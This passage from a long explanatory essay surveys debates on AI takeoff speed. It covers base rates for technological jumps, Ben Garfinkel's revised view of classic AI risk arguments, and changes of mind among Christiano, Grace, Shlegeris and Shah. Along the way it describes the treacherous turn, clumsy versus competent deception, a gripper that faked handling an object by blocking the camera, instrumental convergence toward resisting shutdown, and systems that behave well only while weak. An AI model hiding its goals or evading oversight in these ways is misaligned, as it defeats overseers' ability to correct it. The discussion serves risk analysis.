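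In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged whether it had progressed suddenly. Nineteen seemed to have a jump, and 12 of those jumps were big. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave 4 in 50, and he rounded that to 10%.

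The result depends on Sempere's judgement and on that guess of one third. A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' study pointed out that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field can easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare, and a jump in one part of AI might not matter for safety. Still, it is reassuring that a differently chosen sample gives a figure of 10% of technologies, compared with AI Impacts' 32% of trends. The true figure for technology in general is probably closer to Sempere's.

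#### The choice of measure

The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship size had been growing exponentially. But AI Impacts used warships as a proxy for ships in general, and warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that approaches infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the damage they did. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

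Jumps were most common in product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Three measures were meant to capture overall value, including the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and none of them jumped, though overall value was also the hardest thing to measure. This gives some support to Christiano, who defines takeoff using world output, one of the broadest measures there is. The finding is less reassuring if an AI could gain a decisive advantage through one narrow ability, such as designing weapons.

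Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed in a single flight in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. AI progress could jump in the same way if some important task, such as running a research project unaided, requires several abilities and the last one arrives late. People might still see such a jump coming. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused.

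A commenter on Sempere's post objects that, with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, people can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter suggests asking instead whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. This is a fair challenge for AI safety, because governments would have little time to react if only a few specialists were following the graph on which progress looked smooth. The objection applies less to AI Impacts, which searched for measures that would show a jump and often failed to find one.

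#### Years are a poor unit for a fast-moving field

In another comment on the same post, someone imagines a secret American project that has spent a trillion dollars on AI while its largest rivals spend about $100 million each. The largest AI projects were then increasing their computing power so quickly that this 10,000-fold advantage would equal slightly under four years of progress. The commenter concludes that it might not count even as a small jump under AI Impacts' method.

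AI Impacts only counts jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, but in a field that moves as fast as AI, a three-year jump could leave every competitor far behind. So even if AI progress counted as continuous by this standard, that wouldn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage.

#### What AI researchers know about AI

Sempere's estimate for AI was about 30%, three times his base rate for technology in general. He set it higher partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He admitted that he hadn't made the adjustment in a principled way. Other commenters disputed the GPT-3 example, since the model followed a trend set by earlier language models.

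The lower the base rate, the stronger the specific evidence has to be. If an argument about AI triples the odds of a jump, a starting probability of 14% rises to about a third, while one of 1% rises only to about 3%. The 2018 list started from a figure closer to 1%, so moderately good arguments could be dismissed. After the 2020 study, the same arguments deserve more attention, even if they are no stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the study's main authors, is among those who object to relying on the base rate for AI.

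In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan suggested that people shouldn't expect a sudden jump from a random technology, but it isn't crazy to imagine one if there is a decent argument for it. Grace thought that was about right.

She also saw the record of other technologies as a reason to doubt that AI would become very good at AI research overnight, since that would itself be a sudden jump. But once AI was doing much of the research, recursive self-improvement would be a strange enough process that she wouldn't dismiss an explosion just because other technologies rarely jump.

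## Why did Ben Garfinkel stop relying on the sudden-jump argument?

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and at first found its arguments about a single AI system causing havoc quite convincing. By 2020, when he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he no longer did. He now thought an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) from an AI accident was roughly ten times less likely than he had once believed.

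Garfinkel (2018) publicly questioned the argument in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a London talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). He said the standard story of an AI disaster begins with a massive jump in a single system's capabilities, but that it wasn't clear anyone should expect such jumps. He recommended Grace's and Christiano's writing on the subject. When someone asked whether people's reasons for working on AI had drifted, he gave himself as an example. He had first worried mostly about accidents, but now put relatively more weight on the risk that AI would destabilise the world, for instance by making war between great powers more likely. He thought this change might have been sensible but was also something of a warning sign, because people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it may be rationalising.

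Garfinkel gave his reasons at length in a podcast interview with Howie Lempel, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that makes the podcast, released it in July 2020. After the release, Garfinkel said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded the interview about a year earlier. 80,000 Hours put the first recording nine months before the release and said the two men had re-recorded parts of it. The interview therefore probably reflects mostly what he thought in 2019. *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which a colleague wrote in February 2019, also credits many of its ideas to him.

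### The brain in a box

Garfinkel's first objection was that the classic arguments assume AI will develop in a particular way, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing a phrase from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for years of narrow tools, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose disease from images, and these barely change the world. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody produces a single system that has no real precedent and is about as capable as a human at almost everything.

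Most of the published debate is about whether a human-level system, once it exists, would quickly become superintelligent. Garfinkel wanted to keep this step separate from the arrival of the human-level system, and he named the two steps in a draft, *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). Issawiki's pages on the two terms define "sudden emergence" as a jump from mostly inconsequential AI systems to extremely capable ones, and "explosive aftermath" as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Bostrom's argument about self-improvement mainly supports an explosive aftermath. Garfinkel couldn't recall anything in *Superintelligence* that directly argued for sudden emergence over a smoother alternative.

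In the smoother alternative, AI systems learn to do a few more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general and more independent. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most of it, and many other systems are superhuman in some way. Garfinkel also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's idea that specialised systems might keep outperforming general ones, so that very general systems never matter much.

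Lempel asked why a narrow AI that was very good at programming AI wouldn't cause a jump anyway. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks, such as those the staff of a company like Intel do to produce a new chip, and that AI would take them over bit by bit. Lempel then suggested that the jump might come when one system contributed more to AI progress than all the others combined. Garfinkel agreed that its lead might then grow, but said that a system could get that far ahead only if a jump had already happened.

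This is a good reply to the idea that self-improvement starts from nothing, but it's less convincing about the last few tasks. If AI does 90% of the research instantly and people still do the other 10% at the old speed, research can run at most ten times faster. That limit disappears when AI takes over the rest. Garfinkel discussed this human bottleneck himself. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that technology and the economy would eventually change radically faster than they do now. If that happened, he put the chance that the transition would take two years or less below 5%.

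Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. AI had so far progressed through growing computing power and many piecemeal improvements, and he thought technologies in general tended to progress continuously. He had also found very little written in defence of the "brain in a box" scenario. For example, he knew of nothing longer than a page that used human evolution to argue for a jump.

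Someone had suggested to Garfinkel that he was unfairly discounting arguments because nobody had written them up. That criticism is partly fair, since how much has been published in defense of an idea is weak evidence of whether it is true. His general view of technology may also have been too confident. He first recorded the interview before Grace raised her estimate of how common jumps are, which she did in 2020. Garfinkel said that a careful comparison between human evolution and AI development was most likely to raise his estimate. Ngo's 2020 critique of Christiano partly provides that comparison, though it ends in rough probabilities.

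### Why smooth progress gives people time to notice mistakes

If progress is smooth, people can see powerful AI coming. Computers, for example, get faster predictably enough that nobody expects a sudden 10,000-fold jump in speed. Garfinkel admitted that foresight doesn't guarantee a good response, citing climate change, but he thought people were still much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. By the time powerful AI arrived, they would also have new AI tools to help them test and monitor other systems.

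In the question session, Garfinkel emphasized trial and error. No single training run decides the outcome of a smooth takeoff. Developers carry out many runs over many years and produce systems of middling ability for every part of the economy. If the usual training methods tend to give AI bad goals, some of those systems should misbehave visibly, and do limited damage, long before any system could destroy the world. Developers can then test remedies on the weak systems and adjust them as the systems improve.

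Bostrom's treacherous turn is an obvious problem for this argument, because an AI that hides its goals until it can win gives no warning. Garfinkel replied in the interview with Lempel and colleagues that clumsy deception should come before competent deception. He described a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object. Lempel asked whether AI systems might wait to lie until they were confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel thought people would still catch some of them, even if they got away with it 90% of the time, because there would be so many systems. At those odds, the chance that 50 independent lies all succeed is about half a percent.

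The arithmetic assumes that the lies are independent and that the liars are willing to take the risk. An AI that understands what it would lose if it were caught may wait, and many copies of the same AI would probably all make the same decision. The gripper isn't much evidence about this, since there is no reason to think it had any notion of deceiving anyone. So Garfinkel's reply requires a period when AI systems can attempt deception but can't yet judge when it will work. A smooth takeoff makes such a period likely, but the period may be too short for anyone to find a remedy.

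Garfinkel also said that the treacherous turn explains why tests might fail to expose a dangerous system, but not why people would have built a system that both wants to destroy the world and can. This point doesn't depend on smooth progress, but the rest of his case for early warning does. He readily agreed that the more sudden the progress, the less time people have to notice a fault and the fewer systems they have to notice it in.

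### Why he thought goals and abilities develop together

Garfinkel accepted Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI could pursue almost any goal intelligently. His second objection was to the further assumption that making AI capable and giving it goals are separate projects. If they are, safety researchers must work out how to give AI the right goals before other people make it superintelligent.

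Garfinkel argued that a system's goals and abilities usually take shape together. In a thermostat, a metal strip that bends as it warms gives the device its apparent goal of a steady temperature and also enables it to achieve that goal. A system that learns from rewards starts out acting more or less at random, and the rewards gradually shape both its apparent goal and how well it pursues it.

Suppose a developer trains a house-cleaning robot in simulation by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot will learn to throw out dusty valuables and tear open cushions to get at the dust inside. The developer will notice long before it becomes what Garfinkel called a "superintelligent dust destroyer". No simple rule covers everything people want from a cleaner, so the robot won't be useful until researchers find ways for it to learn human preferences, perhaps from feedback or by watching people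 clean. Researchers working on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, were already developing such methods. Garfinkel concluded that slow progress on goals would also delay the deployment of capable systems, which makes the deadline for solving alignment less urgent.

The claim that training shapes goals and abilities together could be just as true of one enormous training run as of continuous progress. But the reassurance Garfinkel took from it depends partly on progress being continuous, because developers have to notice the goals going wrong while the system is still weak.

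It's also easier to see that a robot is wrecking a house than that an AI city planner is designing a subtly bad city. Garfinkel took this example from Christiano and used it to describe an "unhappy valley" where alignment methods are good enough to make a system seem useful but not to make it safe. This is probably the most serious gap in his second objection, since commercial pressure will push developers to fix faults that customers can see.

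A questioner thought GPT-3 looked more like a case of ability coming first and goals later. Garfinkel answered that GPT-3's goal, so far as it had one, was to produce text that wouldn't be surprising on the internet, and that training had given it this goal along with the skill. Turning it into a great novelist would mean changing both. The same questioner argued that the entanglement of goals and ability could even be bad news, because developers might know which goals they wanted but only be able to build capable AI with other goals.

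Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but expected the bad goals to be obvious, in which case no sane developer would deploy the system. A catastrophe would then happen only if a government built such an AI as a doomsday weapon, or if a group built one to destroy humanity. He thought both unlikely, partly because few people want to destroy humanity and governments would have strong reasons to stop them. His answer covers visibly terrible goals, like the dust robot's, but not those of a system in the unhappy valley.

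His third objection concerned "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals would lead a sufficiently capable AI to seize resources and resist being switched off. He accepted this but thought it was weak evidence about the AI that people will build. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one window open, but engineers build planes with the windows closed. This point about reasoning from possible designs doesn't depend on smooth progress either, but his confidence that AI developers would avoid the bad designs partly does, because it came largely from his other two objections.

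### How far he moved

Lempel asked Garfinkel how much less weight he gave the argument than "a year and a half ago or something". He said probably a lot less. He recalled first reading *Superintelligence* and guessed that his estimate of the likelihood of an existential safety failure had dropped by roughly an order of magnitude. It isn't clear whether he was measuring from that first reading or from the time Lempel asked about.

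In the question session, Garfinkel put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within the next century at 0.1–1%. Someone inferred that his earlier estimate must have been 1–10%, and suggested about 10% for people who find the classic arguments convincing and about 1% for people who don't. Garfinkel said those numbers sounded reasonable and were roughly his own. But the tenfold fall applied only to accidents, while the question about the next century covered every way AI might cause a catastrophe. He had told Lempel that his concern about the other ways had risen a decent amount, though not enough to offset the fall.

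Takeoff speed cannot explain the whole fall either. Suppose he came to give a sudden jump a 5% probability and thought accidents could be catastrophic only after a jump. For this change alone to cause a tenfold fall, he would have had to give a jump a probability of about 50% before. He never stated an earlier figure, and his other two objections must also have contributed. Still, he called sudden emergence one of the biggest cruxes for how worried people should be about AI.

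Garfinkel attributed the change to arguments rather than new evidence. He said many people, himself included, had become more sceptical over the previous two or three years, at least partly because of new criticisms and better versions of old ones. His example was Christiano's 2018 essay, which he thought had been influential in the community and could have appeared in the mid-2000s. He didn't say the essay had changed his own mind, though he was recommending Christiano's work on the subject by the time of his 2018 talk. He also told Lempel that Hanson's 2008 arguments had held up well, and he praised Grace's blog posts.

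Garfinkel's earlier view is less well documented than his later one. He clearly said that the classic arguments, which include a massive jump, had convinced him, but he also said he was "a bit fuzzy" about what he had believed a few years before. His account still meets the test for a documented revision, though the evidence for the earlier view is his own recollection.

Garfinkel still worried about AI. He thought a 0.1–1% risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work, and that wars or bad institutions became relatively more important if progress was gradual. He also still worried about accidents in general, because AI already had safety problems and future systems would be far more powerful. One newer concern was "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a system with goals that differ from those its developers rewarded. Garfinkel said he didn't properly understand the argument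 for it, but expected gradual progress to expose the problem early if it was real.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

One questioner asked whether a group could pull far ahead even in a fairly smooth takeoff, if it built an AI significantly more intelligent than a human a few months before its rivals and put it in charge of many powerful narrow systems. Garfinkel replied that in a smooth takeoff there's no clear moment at which a group "has" general AI, and that AI would take over the management of other systems gradually. He said that the smoother the progress, the harder it is to explain how one group would get far ahead, but he was unsure how unsmooth progress would have to be for that to happen.

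That leaves the objection mostly unanswered, because a continuous takeoff can still be short enough for a lead of months to matter. When Garfinkel told Lempel that nobody could overlook widespread deception, he was imagining changes that unfold over decades. His case for early warning therefore requires a takeoff that is long as well as continuous, and he argued less fully for the length than for the continuity.

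The questioner also doubted that several badly aligned AIs would keep each other in check. Garfinkel agreed, and compared humanity's position to that of endangered gorillas, who shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He didn't consider the spread of power a major protection against misaligned AI, because most of the systems would still have to be safe for it to work.

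In the same exchange, Garfinkel discussed an AI that seems well behaved in training but behaves badly once it is the most powerful agent on Earth. He said that for this to happen, a promising method of teaching AI human preferences would have to produce a murderous system, and people would have to miss the signs until it was too late. He doubted the first because he thought only a terrible method would miss its target by so much. He doubted the second because he expected continuous progress, and he said the risk would presumably be higher without it.

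A different questioner said that the classic arguments apply directly to deep reinforcement learning, a standard method that trains an AI to maximise a reward. The questioner's example was the system that chooses what Facebook users see, assuming Facebook trains it to keep them engaged. Garfinkel expected more training to cause social harms such as addiction, but nothing that threatened humanity. If the reward was the length of a browsing session, the system would have no long-term aims, and it would have to try a lot of strange and unrewarding behaviour before it learned to manipulate the outside world. The questioner pointed out that Facebook would want to reward long-term engagement, since a post that starts a furious argument today may drive the user away for months. This seems right, and it defeats Garfinkel's point about long-term aims, but not his point about how much unrewarding behaviour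 the system would have to try first.

Someone suggested that the classic arguments were vague and overextended, but not wrong. Garfinkel agreed about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which he considered true but nowhere near enough to establish a high risk. But the arguments also assumed that growth would increase in a sudden, extreme and localised way, and he said that if this turned out to be unlikely, one of their premises would be mistaken.

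Garfinkel (2022) returned to the subject on 19 June 2022 in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, arguing that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky about AI risk. One of his examples of overconfidence was Yudkowsky's old expectation that AI progress would be extremely discontinuous and localised and wouldn't need much computing power. After a long discussion, Garfinkel added a comment under the post about what he had got wrong. The first change he said he would make was to either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

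## Who else said that the arguments moved them towards gradual takeoff?

Garfinkel explained his reasons at length, but most of the others who said the arguments had moved them wrote only a sentence or two on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had posted *Arguments about fast takeoff*. The main exception is Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who leaned towards gradual takeoff in 2020, although MIRI was the organisation most associated with the opposite view.

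Christiano wrote in the post that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. In February 2018, Grace observed that many who had thought about the question gave a substantial probability to "local takeoff", in which one project or system pulls away from the rest. She didn't find the arguments for it very compelling, but took its popularity as a sign that she was probably missing something.

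### The replies to Christiano's post

One reader replied that the post had moved them towards continuous takeoff. The section on chimpanzees influenced them most, because they hadn't noticed how little evolution had been selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence. They also found it important that a slow takeoff means more change, sooner. Until then, they had been "rounding" slow takeoff to a position that underestimated how capable AI could become.

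The point about chimpanzees is a reason to think a jump is less likely, whereas the point about more change sooner only describes what a slow takeoff would be like. But someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful, and thinks "slow takeoff" means it won't, will reject slow takeoff for the wrong reason. Correcting that misunderstanding can change their mind without any new evidence about AI.

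The chimpanzee argument alone shouldn't change anyone's view very much. A reader who starts with even odds on a jump, then decides that the human leap multiplies those odds by four, would give a jump an 80% probability. Suppose Christiano then persuades the reader that evolution had a one in two chance of producing such a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly. By his reasoning, the leap can then at most double the odds, which gives 67%, so the reader would still expect a jump.

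The person who replied to Christiano gave no probabilities, but said fast takeoff had seemed "at the very least like a simplifying assumption", because they felt unequipped to predict what would happen between AI's first radical effects and strongly superintelligent AI. Part of the appeal of fast takeoff may have been that it was easier to think about, since a sudden jump would remove that period.

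The comment is good evidence of what the reader believed after reading the post, and fairly good evidence of what they believed before, since they had little time to forget. But it doesn't show whether the reader worked on AI safety, so it can't count as a documented case of a researcher changing their view.

Another commenter, announcing that LessWrong would feature the post, said the chimpanzee argument "seems to have surprised many people including me". This is first-hand evidence only of the commenter's own surprise, but at least one other reader, Qiaochu, said the point was new. Neither said which kind of takeoff they had expected before, or that the argument had changed their view.

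Qiaochu thought about the post for five minutes with pen and paper, then wrote a summary that Christiano accepted: developers trade off qualities such as generality and speed, and the best available combinations are likely to improve gradually. Qiaochu found this reasonably persuasive but doubted that other people meant the same thing by "slow" and "fast".

Another commenter in the thread found Christiano more convincing than they usually found Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. They couldn't tell whether Christiano's view was different or just better presented. If it was just better presented, they could have reached the same conclusion ten years earlier.

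Raemon replied that before the post, they had associated "slow takeoff" with a vague sense that ordinary institutions would handle AI and that there was no need to worry. This partly supports Raemon's 2024 recollection of having long misunderstood the term. Raemon called Christiano's framing the most useful yet, but wasn't sure they were convinced, and still expected recursive self-improvement to change the shape of the curve.

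Raemon also posted a graph of takeoff curves. Another reader fairly complained that it didn't define its vertical axis or put dates on its horizontal axis, but it became one of the most popular things in the thread.

Christiano's answers in the comments changed how some people understood him. He told one participant that he expected only months to pass between AI that was better than humans at everything and a "singularity". If people hadn't solved alignment, he expected them to be dead before either. The participant had taken his talk of "crazy" events to mean unpredictable ones, not ones in which most humans die, and said that the correction considerably changed how they saw the disagreement. They didn't say that they had adopted Christiano's position.

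One reader, however, reported that the post made them less inclined to expect a continuous takeoff. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo later critiqued the chimpanzee argument, which he called influential, and he made a small update towards very fast takeoff while writing the critique.

### The LessWrong review

LessWrong users later nominated the forum posts from 2018 that they thought most valuable and voted on them. The results came out in January 2020, nearly two years after Christiano's post.

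One person who nominated *Arguments about fast takeoff* said they had moved "quite strongly" towards continuous takeoff, but "from a position of ignorance". The post gave them a first opinion rather than replacing an earlier belief in a sudden jump. If enough newcomers form their views this way, the average view in a field can shift a long way even if nobody who believes in a sudden jump changes their mind.

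The same person wanted to nominate AI Impacts' work on the subject but thought nobody had posted it on LessWrong. They added it after someone pointed out that it was there. They didn't say how much it had contributed to their change of view. If it contributed, they were relying on the low estimate that Grace raised in April 2020.

Two nominations were largely about Raemon's graph. One nominator said that Christiano's arguments were key but that the graph best summarised their "main update". The post had helped them picture the period before AGI more clearly and had changed how they talked about it. They didn't say whether they had moved towards gradual takeoff, and they may only have changed their idea of what a gradual takeoff would look like, as Raemon had. The other nominator was more inclined to nominate the post for the graph than for anything Christiano had written.

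Another nominator called the arguments some of the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in recent years and wrote that they had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly". This may well be right, but the nominator didn't name anyone or say which way opinions shifted, so it's the weakest kind of evidence.

One less enthusiastic reviewer praised the post for being charitable to people who disagreed with Christiano, but thought its claims were more like opinions. They argued against including it among the best posts of the year because it came from the middle of a conversation and would be hard to follow for anyone who hadn't read much of the earlier debate.

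These comments probably overstate how persuasive the post was, because people rarely nominate a post that didn't influence them. One person may also have written several of the comments, in 2018 or during the review, so there may be fewer commenters than comments.

### Buck Shlegeris

In a podcast conversation with Rohin Shah that came out in April 2020, Shlegeris said that when he was 18 and reading about AI risk, he had casually imagined a group of people solving alignment in their lab while they built an AGI and the rest of the world ignored them. By 2020 he put the probability of a gradual takeoff at about 70%. In that case, he said, the world would be "going insane around everyone" by the time anyone built human-level AI.

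He cited Christiano's arguments in support, including the one about recursive self-improvement, which he found plausible.

Shlegeris also had an example of his own. He thought that even if AI could never become more intelligent than an octopus, it might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If so, and if octopus-level AI arrives before human-level AI, the world will have changed radically before the dangers he was worried about appear. The example illustrates Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. Like that claim, it works only if the weaker AI exists for long enough that people can put it to use.

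The recent history of AI made a jump seem less likely to Shlegeris. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, were about 20 years old before they did well on a major image-labelling test. LSTMs, a kind of network used for language, had also been around for a long time before they worked well. Shlegeris thought progress was coming largely from applying fairly unremarkable ideas to more computing power and data, and he would have been surprised if that couldn't continue until AI transformed the world. To expect a fast takeoff, he would have to believe that some other approach would transform the world first.

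He thought this was possible. He said physicists could have discovered relativity 50 years earlier, so some fields do have to wait for an idea. He guessed that the number of very bright people who had wanted to be AI researchers since they were teenagers had grown tenfold or more in a decade. If AI had been short of such people, the increase might produce a new approach that reached human level quickly.

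Shlegeris agreed that this sounded insane. He thought AI Impacts' list of technologies whose progress hadn't jumped was strong evidence against it, though Grace raised her estimate that same month.

#### Was it a change of mind?

Elsewhere in the conversation, Shlegeris described a much clearer change of mind about a different argument. He had once accepted that any rational AI would act as if it were maximising some measure of value, and would therefore seek power, but he now said he had been wrong to find this persuasive. Any behaviour, even a robot twitching forever, maximises some measure of value, so the argument doesn't show that an AI will seek power.

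He described how he had once pictured takeoff, gave a later probability and argued for the later view, but he didn't say that those arguments had made him give up the earlier picture. His account therefore meets the test for a documented revision only on a generous reading. He was also describing the earlier view from memory, probably many years later, since he mentioned having been on LessWrong around 2012. He had imagined the scene "casually", which suggests that he may never have reasoned his way to expecting a jump.

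Shlegeris wasn't very firm in his later view either, and said he might change his mind if he thought about it for another hour. He also wanted someone to write out a detailed path for AI, with the size of the world economy in every year until an intelligence explosion. The only plausible and consistent path he knew how to write was a "ridiculously fast takeoff". Like the reader who had called fast takeoff a simplifying assumption, he found gradual takeoff harder to picture, even though he thought it more likely.

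Expecting a gradual takeoff did little to reassure him. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, at least 50 times Garfinkel's estimate for the next century. He thought the speed of takeoff mattered less than whether researchers found alignment methods that cost developers very little extra, and he gave them only about a 30% chance of finding them in time. He expected that without such methods, competition would make even a gradual takeoff dangerous, because if the leading company held back its newest system for a year, its rivals would overtake it.

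Shlegeris also doubted how much developers would learn from testing weaker systems, though he agreed that it would help somewhat. He thought some problems might not appear in an AI with a dog's abilities but would appear in one with a human's. Garfinkel's argument, by contrast, had relied heavily on people finding and fixing faults in weak systems. This difference helps explain how both could lean towards gradual takeoff and disagree so much about the danger.

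### Barnett, MacAskill and Karnofsky

This list leaves out three well-known people, Matthew Barnett, Will MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky, because none of them is known to have said that he used to expect a sudden takeoff and that an argument changed his mind. Barnett defended the idea of continuous takeoff in 2019. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

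Other researchers may have said in an interview or a comment thread that the arguments moved them towards gradual takeoff. Without such a statement, a researcher's later support for gradual takeoff isn't evidence that they changed their mind, because they may have expected it all along.

Garfinkel, Shlegeris, and two LessWrong users, one a reader and the other a nominator, all give first-hand accounts of moving towards gradual takeoff. Garfinkel and Shlegeris are established researchers. The nominator was forming a first opinion, while the other three describe moving at least partly away from an earlier view. Only Garfinkel says outright that he had once found the case for a sudden jump convincing.

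## Did Christiano, Grace and Shah change their minds, or hold gradual views from the start?

Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and Rohin Shah are probably the best-known defenders of gradual takeoff, and there is no public record of any of them expecting a sudden one. By 2014, Christiano and Grace doubted important parts of the case for sudden takeoff. Shah joined the field in 2017 and by 2019 thought gradual takeoff much more likely. If people like them gained prominence while advocates of sudden takeoff lost it, the field's apparent view would have shifted even if nobody had changed their mind.

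Christiano and Shah did become more prominent. Alexander wrote in 2022 that Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the leading gradualist. Shah was a graduate student in 2019 and now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

### Christiano

The earliest dated evidence of Christiano's view is his 2014 note in Grace's reading group, where he doubted that one well-funded team could outcompete the rest of the world. His doubt concerned how far ahead a project could get, so it supports a gradual view only indirectly.

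By February 2018, people who followed Christiano's work knew that he expected a gradual takeoff. One person who replied to his post *Arguments about fast takeoff* already knew his basic view and had expected a more convincing defence of it, so reading the post made them less inclined to expect a continuous takeoff. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments, because anyone who can predict that an argument will persuade them should be persuaded already. For example, if a reader thinks gradual takeoff is 60% likely and a strong essay would raise that to 70%, a weak essay should lower it.

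Christiano also said he wrote the post partly to draw out an argument for fast takeoff that made sense to him. One problem, he said, was that people believed in fast takeoff for wildly different reasons. He doesn't sound like someone who had recently given up that belief, though he could have held it years earlier. He doesn't seem to have said when he formed his view.

Christiano was also less sure of gradual takeoff than his reputation suggests. In 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander hadn't realised until he talked to Christiano. That made Christiano about as confident in gradual takeoff as Shlegeris, who gave it 70%. Garfinkel, who had once believed the classic arguments, ended up more confident than either, giving a really large jump less than a 10% chance. The three weren't estimating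 exactly the same event, though, because Christiano's economic test would count some takeoffs as fast that Garfinkel might not call a really large jump.

A researcher who starts with even odds on a sudden takeoff would reach Christiano's one-in-three chance after seeing evidence that only halves those odds. So people could come to favor a gradual takeoff on fairly modest evidence, and many who did may still have taken a sudden one seriously.

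In 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. This is consistent with the gradual takeoff he described in 2018, which also accelerates, though it sounds more urgent than his earlier work.

### Grace

Grace's reading-group notes show that in October 2014 she doubted Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff. Her earlier view is less clear, because she had worked at MIRI. In her 2021 interview with Filan, she recalled being a junior employee there and helping to edit *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky analysed how self-improving AI might grow. She remembered it mostly as a call for a new field of research, and saw some of AI Impacts' work as an answer to that call. Editing the paper doesn't mean she agreed with it, so she may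 have been sceptical all along, or she may have given up MIRI's view before October 2014.

Grace held her view tentatively in 2018. In the post where she called the debate "disappointing" at changing minds, she wrote that none of the arguments for a jump seemed that compelling to her "yet". She asked readers which arguments they found convincing, and offered to consider publishing short essays by people who thought she had represented one badly.

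Three years later, she told Filan that she didn't know of any written response to AI Impacts' list of arguments, though she might have missed one. She thought some people had changed their minds somewhat after reading this kind of work, but that overall opinion probably hadn't shifted much. This is only her impression, but it is some evidence, because she had more reason than most to hope that the work had persuaded people.

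Grace's one clearly documented change of mind about sudden progress came in 2020, when she raised her estimate of how often technologies advance in sudden jumps, and explained why. But that estimate concerned technology in general, and in 2021 she was still sceptical of the arguments that AI in particular would advance this way.

One reason Grace gave was that people often claim, without checking, that AI passes quickly from mediocre human ability to superhuman ability. AI Impacts had checked several cases. Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to top human level at draughts, 30 at chess, 30 at Go and 21 at StarCraft. Filan found this puzzling, because humans seem so similar to one another compared with other animals. Grace compared people to wheelbarrows, which may all share a design but can be broken in different ways, so some work far better than others.

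These tasks are narrow, and the results vary. Image classifiers seem to have crossed the human range in about three years, although Grace warned that nobody had good measurements of human performance. The cases are good evidence against the claim that AI always crosses the human range quickly, but weaker evidence about how quickly a general system would cross it.

Grace also described a kind of jump she does expect. If programmers spent decades improving chess programs and someone then wrote one for "shmess", an invented game much like chess, shmess programs would go from nothing to very good almost at once. She suggested that the human leap might have happened this way, with skills that apes already had turning out to be useful for something new. Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is similar. The example also suggests that AI could surprise people if developers improve a system for one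 purpose and someone then finds that it is nearly ready for another.

Grace also told Filan that humanity is in a sense already in a slow intelligence explosion. AI Impacts had said in 2018 that a certain kind of quantitative model could change its view on recursive self-improvement, and she still hadn't seen one.

### Shah

Shah's view first appears in notes from a 2018 conversation with Filan. Both were then graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and they published a write-up in 2020. They discussed "security mindset", by which they meant treating a problem as real as soon as somebody can explain how it might arise, and not trusting an AI to behave well without a formal proof. Shah thought this mattered less if AI's power grew over several years than if conceptual breakthroughs could increase it suddenly. He preferred to detect problems as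 they appeared and fix them.

Filan, who was on the other side of that argument, does seem to have changed his mind about takeoff. He had recently come to agree with two posts arguing that a slow takeoff was more likely, probably those of Christiano and AI Impacts, and was unsure how this should affect his other views about alignment. In the 2021 interview with Grace, he said he might initially have found some of the arguments for fast takeoff compelling. Together, these statements come close to documenting a change of mind. The evidence for Filan's later view is unusually good because Shah took notes during the conversation, but the evidence for his earlier view is only one hedged remark.

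#### The 2019 interview

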